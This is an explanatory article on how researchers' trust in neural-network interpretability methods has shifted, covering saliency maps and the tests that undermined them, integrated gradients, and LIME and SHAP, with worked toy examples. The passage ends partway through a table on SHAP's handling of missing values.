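# How Researchers' Agreement on Interpretability Methods for Neural Networks Has Changed

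## What is there to explain in a neural network, and what counts as agreement?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a trained neural network behaves as it does and what happens inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples; a programmer writes only the surrounding code. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT all work this way. Their developers choose the training procedure and the data but have to find out afterwards what the network has learned. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traces the problem to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on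 inside".

Interpretability research is also known by an older and broader term, explainable AI (XAI). Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to work out the computation inside a network. Since the early 2010s, researchers have changed their minds several times about which methods to trust. Researchers don't vote on methods, so any claim that they agree on one needs other evidence.

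### A network small enough to read

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the training procedure on which nearly all later networks rely. One of their networks sorted rows of pixels into symmetric and non-symmetric ones. According to Bau, they examined its weights and found a correct algorithm that they could follow. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call the 1986 paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability.

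A smaller network for the same task is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its input is a row of four pixels, each black (1) or white (0). The row is symmetric if the first pixel matches the fourth and the second matches the third. The network has an input layer that holds the four pixel values, a hidden layer of two neurons, and an output layer of one neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the results. Each hidden neuron passes on its total if the total is positive, and 0 otherwise. The first hidden neuron has the weights 1, 2, −2 and −1, and the second has the same weights with the signs reversed. The output neuron starts from 1 and subtracts whatever the two hidden neurons pass on. An output of 1 means "symmetric", and 0 or less means "not symmetric".

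A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. For the row 1001, both hidden neurons have an activation of 0, and the output is 1. For the row 1000, the first hidden neuron has an activation of 1, and the output is 0. The weights stay the same from row to row, while the activations change.

The network's eight hidden weights, two output weights and one starting value determine its output for all sixteen possible rows. Someone could recite these eleven numbers and still not understand what the network does. The explanation is that it tests for symmetry by subtracting each pixel from its mirror image, counting the inner pair double so that a mismatch there cannot cancel a mismatch in the outer pair. If all the weights had the same size, the network would classify the row 1010 as symmetric. Someone who understands this can write down the weights for a row of six pixels without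 training anything.

AlexNet, the image classifier whose win in a 2012 recognition contest set off the boom in deep learning, has 62 million adjustable numbers, according to Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, 2020). Researchers can look up every number and compute any activation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (*What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, 2019) observed that researchers cannot say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

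Lillicrap and Kording argued that we lack a compact description of neural networks. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short list of rules is known for Go, and a player who has learned any small number of rules still has a great deal left to learn. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks trained on rich data resemble Go, because their weights mostly hold information about a complicated world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them. But they thought someone might discover an intermediate language in which a person could write a working image classifier directly, as one can write the pixel network.

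Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even if a developer finds it overwhelming, because it consists of explicit rules in understandable terms. They also found no consensus on what "interpretability" means, so some disagreements about whether a method "explains" a network are partly about what the words mean.

### An output, a representation or an algorithm

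A loan applicant may want to know why a model rejected their application. A linguist may want to know whether a language model keeps track of grammar, and an engineer who has to vouch for a system may want to know how it reaches its answers. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, separate these goals into explaining particular outputs, "semantic interpretation" (finding what a network represents), and "algorithmic interpretation" (finding what operations it performs on those representations).

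Each of these has a different answer for the pixel network. The network rejected the row 1000 because the first pixel is black and the last is white. Its first hidden neuron represents how far the left half of the row outweighs the right, with the inner pixels counting double. Its algorithm is to subtract mirror-image pixels and check that the result is zero. The answer about the row 1000 is correct, but it doesn't help predict what the network does with 0110.

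| Object of explanation | Method | What it gives the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Saliency map | A heat map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive |
| | LIME | A simple model that imitates the network in the neighbourhood of one input |
| | SHAP | A share of the output for each part of the input, by a rule from game theory |
| | Attention weights | The proportions in which a language model mixes information from different words |
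| | Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the input that would change the output |
| Representation | Feature visualisation | An image that strongly activates a chosen neuron |
| | Probe | A small classifier that reads a chosen property from the activations |
| | Sparse autoencoder | A second network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large dictionary |
| | Natural language autoencoder | A description of an activation in words, with a check on whether the words suffice to rebuild it |
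| Algorithm | Ablation | The change in behaviour after switching off part of the network |
| | Activation patching | The effect of copying an activation from one run into another |
| | Circuit discovery | A set of connected parts that together carry out a task |

These categories overlap. Attention weights are internal quantities, yet researchers mostly used them to explain outputs. A probe alone shows only that researchers can read some information from the activations, not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore call a method mechanistic only if it works on a network's internals and also intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. A probe qualifies under that rule once researchers alter the activations along the direction it found and observe a change in the network's behaviour.

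Researchers' interest has moved down the table over time, and Davies and Khakzar link this shift to changes in the models. When most networks were classifiers trained for one task, "explanation" usually meant scoring the parts of an input. Once developers began to train general-purpose models on huge bodies of text, researchers wanted to know what these models had learned.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

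Whatever an explanation is about, people can judge it by two standards that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. For example, a full list of AlexNet's weights is completely faithful but would convince no one.

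The opposite case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they get better results with the system than without it. The explanations would therefore score well on a test of user performance, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Such an explanation could be the worst possible outcome in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake a convincing account of why a model predicted reoffending for the real one.

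Nobody can therefore check faithfulness just by inspecting an explanation. A person who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Language models make this harder because they write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such explanations favour plausibility, and suggests that training on human preferences may be partly to blame. Researchers use indirect tests instead, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

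### What stands in for a vote

Researchers have no single trusted test of faithfulness, so an outsider has to infer their agreement from what they do and write.

The most visible sign of agreement is which methods people use, but the answer depends on whom one asks. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Concept-based methods, a group that includes sparse autoencoders, accounted for 31% of the papers, and feature attribution (scores for the parts of an input, as in saliency maps and SHAP) for 18%. But when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% reported using feature attribution. The survey sample is small, and a count of papers can miss work that lacks the expected label, a problem that affected the search for "mechanistic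 interpretability" in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that what researchers publish on is a poor guide to what people use.

Using a method also doesn't show that researchers trust it. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents why they had picked a method, 52.9% named ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% named popularity, and only 29.4% named rigorous research backing. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Software can therefore spread through a field because it is easy to use or already popular, whatever its merits.

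Reviews involve more deliberate judgement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several smaller organisations and a number of universities, and a statement that rivals sign jointly carries some weight. But reviews are not fully independent evidence of agreement, because some share authors. Mor Geva and Stella Biderman, for instance, co-wrote both that review and the survey by Barez and colleagues, which in any case does not argue for a single approach.

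Laboratories provide another kind of evidence when they rely on a method for work that matters to them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic developed this method itself, so its use is weaker evidence than a competitor's would be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour, but complains that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret.

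Researchers who come to disagree with their own earlier work deserve particular attention. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata says that much of the field, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons. He has changed his mind about a factual question, though he offers his new view as a working hypothesis.

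Changes of priority are different, because a team can make them and still believe that its old programme was sound. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Neel Nanda and six others announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey described a similar turn at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), citing the growing need to investigate misbehaving models and the worry that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Sometimes disappointing results are among the reasons. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a post in which the Google DeepMind team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave research on them lower priority.

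Refuting an interpretability method requires a definite claim and a test that contradicts it. Barez and colleagues note that some attribution methods proved insensitive to a model's parameters, which ruled out the claim that their heat maps showed what those parameters had learned. Looser refutations are easy to produce, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg thought such disproof by counterexample was unproductive, and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no.

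More often, researchers limit a method to certain uses. Barez and colleagues recommend feature attribution for triage, debugging and a first audit, but consider it insufficient by itself for explaining the internal computation. This view is compatible with the 70.6%, since debugging was among the most common goals in the same survey.

Rule extraction turned a trained network into if-then rules or a decision tree. According to Mueller and colleagues, networks grew until extraction became intractable or produced more rules than anyone could read. Researchers moved on to faster methods without having shown that the old rules were wrong.

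### Timeline

The dates before 2025 follow the histories in Mueller and colleagues, Barez and colleagues and Bau.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Hayashi publishes a technique for extracting rules from trained networks automatically |
| 1994–1995 | Craven and Shavlik extract rules and decision trees from networks |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet image recognition contest |
| 2013–2014 | Simonyan and colleagues introduce saliency maps for image classifiers; Zeiler and Fergus visualise what AlexNet's layers respond to |
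| 2015–2017 | Language researchers take up probes |
| 2016 | Ribeiro and colleagues publish LIME |
| 2017 | Lundberg and Lee publish SHAP; Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| 2018 | Adebayo and colleagues publish sanity checks for saliency maps |
| 2019 | Jain and Wallace, and then Wiegreffe and Pinter, debate whether attention weights explain outputs |
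| 2020 | Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme; Vig and colleagues measure the causal effects of single neurons and attention heads |
| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues publish their study of superposition in toy models |
| 2023–2024 | Several groups apply sparse autoencoders to language models, by mid-2024 at the scale of billions of parameters |
| January 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues publish their review of open problems |
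| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's team announces its turn to pragmatic interpretability |
| May 2026 | Anthropic publishes natural language autoencoders |
| By October 2026 | Cammarata publishes his essay on superposition |
| November 2026 | Barez and colleagues publish their survey |
| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic's team announces its change of priorities |

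## Why did heat maps of important pixels lose researchers' trust?

In the years after AlexNet, saliency maps were the usual way to explain what an image classifier did. In 2017 and 2018 researchers published four papers that tested these maps, and most kinds of map did badly in at least one. Been Kim of Google Brain co-wrote three of the papers, so the four are not fully independent, but each tested something different.

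### From covered patches to gradients

The most direct way to find out which pixels matter is to cover some of them up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell at each position. According to Bau's course notes *Salience Maps* (2024), the results were surprising because nobody had known whether a network would rely on any small part of an image. The score for "Pomeranian", for example, depended mostly on the dog's face. But the method requires running the network hundreds of times for a single image.

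Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, needed only one backward pass. A network's score S for a class is a complicated function of the image. Close to one particular image, however, it behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights in that sum are the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Backpropagation computes all these rates together. The brightness of the map at pixel (i, j) is the size of the gradient there, without its sign:

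M(i, j) = |∂S/∂I(i, j)|

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the values for the colour channels.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a variant that researchers now call guided backpropagation. Many networks use the rule that the hidden neurons of the pixel network follow, ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation carries the gradient R back through such a neuron only if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

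R(below) = R(above) if the neuron was active and R(above) > 0; otherwise 0

The pictures look cleaner, but this rule throws away all evidence that travels through negative gradients.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, gives up on single pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier contains a set of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16, each grid has 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, the average gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

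αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM produces a blurry heat map that highlights, say, the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog. To restore fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied this map by the guided backpropagation map, a method they called Guided Grad-CAM. In an early sign of trouble, they also noticed that guided backpropagation alone gave nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

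### Sensitivity is not contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. People who look at a heat map often want to know the pixel's contribution, meaning how much of the score is due to the pixel being as it is and not absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a one-variable network that these can differ completely:

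f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give the input no importance, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added up the gradients along the whole climb. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

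IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½, and the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the contributions of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 runs of the network.

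The pixel network makes the differences visible. It rejects the row 1000 because the first pixel does not match the last.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, without sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-white baseline | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-black baseline | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

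The plain gradient is largest at the two inner pixels, which match each other and are irrelevant to the rejection. Guided backpropagation gives a blank map because the only active hidden neuron lowers the output. Integrated gradients attributes the rejection either entirely to the first pixel or not to it at all, depending on the baseline. Each of its rows adds up to −1, the correct difference between the output for 1000 and the output for the baseline. Nobody could tell from any of these rows that the network checks for symmetry.

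Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify choosing one attribution method over another, because they had found no experiment that could separate a method's faults from those of the model or from the side effects of altering the image. One axiom is that two networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions, and another is that interchangeable inputs with equal values should get equal attributions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims that these axioms single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved new uniqueness results from different sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

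Which method counts as the unique solution also depends on which axioms one prefers. For example, if a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the first input, while the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves said that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

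### Why the maps spread

None of these methods required altering or retraining the network. The plain gradient needs one backward pass and no labels beyond those used in training, yet Simonyan and colleagues could use it to locate objects. Their method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest. The winner, which used more than image labels, had 29.9%. Simonyan's group had entered a fully supervised method the year before, and its error rate was higher, at 50.0%.

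The maps also seemed to help people. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers which of two kinds of object in a photograph each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Another 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet with maps from the more accurate VGG-16 when both networks had given the same correct answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

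These studies mostly measured plausibility. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with the effects of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so neither method's maps agreed closely with those effects.

### Changing the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and altered them very slightly. The simplest alteration was to randomly add or subtract 8 from each pixel value. The network's answers stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This happened with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. Deliberate attacks, which built up the alteration in many small steps, changed the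 maps more, though integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack. In a photograph of a truck, one attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues worried about doctors using such maps to decide where to take a biopsy.

They did not conclude that the methods were broken. A deep network's score is roughly a patchwork of flat pieces joined at creases, and a tiny step across a crease can turn the gradient in another direction. The maps before and after the step may both be correct, because the network's sensitivity itself has changed. Random noise also rearranged the details of the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. The result is therefore mainly evidence against reading meaning into individual pixels, and against assuming that a map for one image also holds for another that looks identical.

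Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, altered the data and the network together so that the changes cancelled out. Their first network read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Their second read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every value. To compensate, they adjusted the starting value b that each first-layer neuron adds to its total:

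b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Here w stands for the neuron's weights and m for the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, so Kindermans and colleagues argued that the networks' maps should also be the same.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, a common shortcut for estimating contributions, gave different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros, because zero means black to the first network and white to the second. Kindermans and colleagues then used a pattern of checkered boxes as the shift, and the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline.

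Integrated gradients by definition measures contribution relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the map measures. A map therefore can't be interpreted unless its baseline is stated, and a designer who controls the preprocessing can plant a pattern in it. Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalising the data as a partial remedy.

### Changing the network

Guided backpropagation had passed the shift test, but a map that hardly depends on what the network has learned will pass many tests of stability. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for sensitivity rather than stability by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the maps changed.

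"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" first tested Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. The test replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output end to the input, and produced new maps after each step. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many of the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs of those values were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation that takes signs into account fell to zero.

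In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positively relevant, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. Adebayo and colleagues compared this to shuffling the diagnoses of medical scans. They argued that if an explanation stays the same after the shuffling, it cannot have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

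They traced the effect to two causes. First, integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so for a digit on a black background it reproduces the digit's shape almost regardless of the gradient. Second, convolutional networks pick out edges even before training. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a single layer with one random filter already gives edge-like maps, because the pattern of active neurons changes wherever there is an edge. Some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

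Some gradient methods passed the test, although people sometimes say that all of them failed. Bau writes that gradient-based maps from scrambled networks were nearly indistinguishable from the originals and names Grad-CAM as the exception, but the plain gradient also passed. The passes were not entirely clear-cut, however. On one measure of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that for some methods the numerical measures showed a change even though the maps looked much the same.

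In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the test itself. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for an untrained network may reasonably do so too. The similarity then comes from the choice of images and may not be evidence about the method. Photographs in ImageNet, which tend to show one centred object, may have the same problem.

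So they designed tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Maps from an untrained network highlighted both photographs, but after training, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso.

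Yona and Greenfeld accepted that an explanation must depend on the model, but objected that both methods pass with suitable tasks, so the test doesn't separate good methods from bad ones. They showed this with example maps that a reader has to compare by eye, which is weaker evidence than a score over many images. They refuted the broader claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but not the original observation. Someone who applies guided backpropagation to an ordinary photograph may still get much the same map from an untrained network, and so cannot treat the map as evidence of what the network has learned.

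### Removing the pixels

A map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers had tried to check for this by deleting the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this test was misleading, since accuracy could fall largely because the network had never seen images with deleted pixels. When they deleted 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, a network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

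In their remedy, remove-and-retrain, they rank the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the saliency method found the pixels that carry the information, the new networks should do badly. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after they replaced 90% of the pixels, so lower numbers mean better maps.

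| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 |
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |

The three standard methods did worse than chance and worse than an edge detector. VarGrad, which adds random noise to the image 15 times and measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies, did far better than all three. A similar method that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them reached 11.09%. SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages the gradients without squaring them, did not help. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the gap.

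The worse-than-chance result depends partly on how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed values, which put strongly negative pixels last. When they squared the values first, all three methods did slightly better than chance. This is a fairer test of the map that Simonyan and colleagues proposed, because that map also ignores the sign. Still, doing slightly better than chance is a poor result for a method that people use to explain decisions.

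The design is also open to objection because the retrained network is not the one that produced the map, and it may learn to use information that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues conceded this, and also that accuracy may hold up only because the remaining pixels repeat what the deleted ones contained.

Others found a more specific problem when they applied the test to Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had left out. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, while integrated gradients did poorly despite its axioms. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split. When pixels were removed according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy held until 70% of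 them were gone. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM did better partly because its maps are smooth. When they blurred the maps of their own method, its score rose to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias toward smooth maps in the test.

This is probably because removing the pixels marked by a blurry map erases whole regions, while removing those marked by a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can recover what is missing. If so, Grad-CAM scores well partly because its maps are coarse. The same may be true of VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that it tended to remove whole objects.

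| Method | Shifted input | Slightly altered image | Randomised weights | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed | Failed | Passed | Worse than chance; slightly better without signs |
| Guided backpropagation | Passed | Not tested | Failed in Adebayo and colleagues; passed in Yona and Greenfeld | Worse than chance; slightly better without signs |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Not tested | Passed | Among the best on CIFAR-10, perhaps helped by blur |
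| Integrated gradients | Depends on the baseline | Failed, but hardest to attack | Mixed: signs changed, outlines stayed | Worse than chance; slightly better without signs |

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that a family of methods outside the table did well on both of the last two tests. These methods train a second model to find the regions whose removal matters.

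### What people still use them for

Feature attribution remains in wide use, as the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues showed, and Bau calls Grad-CAM "simple, fast, and widely used in practice". Researchers now use the tests when presenting a new map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier that comes with its own saliency maps, and repeats the procedure of Adebayo and colleagues on it. Randomising the weights changed the maps greatly, which rules out the edge-detector problem but does not establish that the maps highlight the right regions.

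Davies and Khakzar regard saliency methods and mechanistic work as complementary, and argue that explaining individual outputs remains crucial in fields such as healthcare. The tests don't rule out using saliency maps for this, if people go on to check what the maps suggest.

Selvaraju and colleagues gave an example of such a check in their original paper. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. The researchers then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

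## Have LIME and SHAP survived their critics?

LIME and SHAP only require running a model on chosen inputs, whereas gradient-based saliency maps require access to a network's internals. People can therefore apply LIME and SHAP to a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a credit-scoring program whose code is secret. Many data scientists still use both methods, although critics have shown that neither reliably predicts what would happen if an input changed, which is often what people want to know.

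### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME imitates a complicated model with a very simple one that only has to be accurate near a single input.

Take a model that scores loan applicants. It gives 10 points for a steady job, 20 for owning a home, and another 20 for having both, so an applicant with both scores 50. To explain this score, LIME

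1. makes altered copies of the input by switching off random parts of it,
2. runs the model on each copy,
3. gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and
4. fits a short linear formula to the weighted results and reports its coefficients.

In a text the parts are words, which LIME deletes. In a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, which it paints grey. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

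Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input, z′ records which parts are on or off, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The loan applicant has only four possible copies, with scores of 50 (job and home), 20 (home only), 10 (job only) and 0 (neither). No linear formula fits all four, because of the bonus for having both. If the copies count equally, the best fit gives 20 points to the job and 30 to the home. If the copy with neither gets almost no weight, those points approach 30 and 40. The model doesn't determine how quickly the weights should shrink as copies become less like the applicant, so someone has to choose. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out that the explanation is also uncertain for a given choice of weights, because LIME normally samples the copies at random.

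The early results were still encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models simple enough for them to know which words mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. They also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%.

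Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. Switching off patches of an image can't reveal that a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", and if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced LIME's adjustable weights with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley had devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP uses the rule to divide a model's output among its input features.

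Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are known. For the loan applicant, v(none) = 0, v(job) = 10, v(home) = 20 and v(both) = 50. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

| Order | Added by the job | Added by the home |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then home | 10 | 40 |
| Home, then job | 30 | 20 |
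| Average | 20 | 30 |

The two contributions add up to 50, and the 20-point bonus is split equally. For n features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the meaning of a missing feature is fixed, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds more. They also found weights with which LIME's fitting procedure computes Shapley values, and called this method Kernel SHAP. With equal weights, LIME's formula gives the loan applicant 45 points instead of 50. Kernel SHAP forces the formula to match the model's output when all features are on and when all are off.

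Computing SHAP values exactly is slow because n features have 2ⁿ combinations, so Kernel SHAP usually uses a sample of them. A later version, TreeSHAP, is fast for models built from decision trees.

### Filling in the missing values

The loan model needs a value for whether the applicant has a job, so calculating v(home) means filling one in. The figures above treat a missing value as "no". Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output for people who share the known values, but Kernel SHAP approximates this by drawing the missing values without regard to the known ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the first approach conditional and the second interventional.

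Suppose that half of all applicants have both a job and a home, and the other half have neither. The same model then gives the same applicant three different explanations:

| Missing values | v(none) | v(job) | v(home) | v(both) | Job's share | Home's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to "no" | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Interventional | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 10 | 15 |
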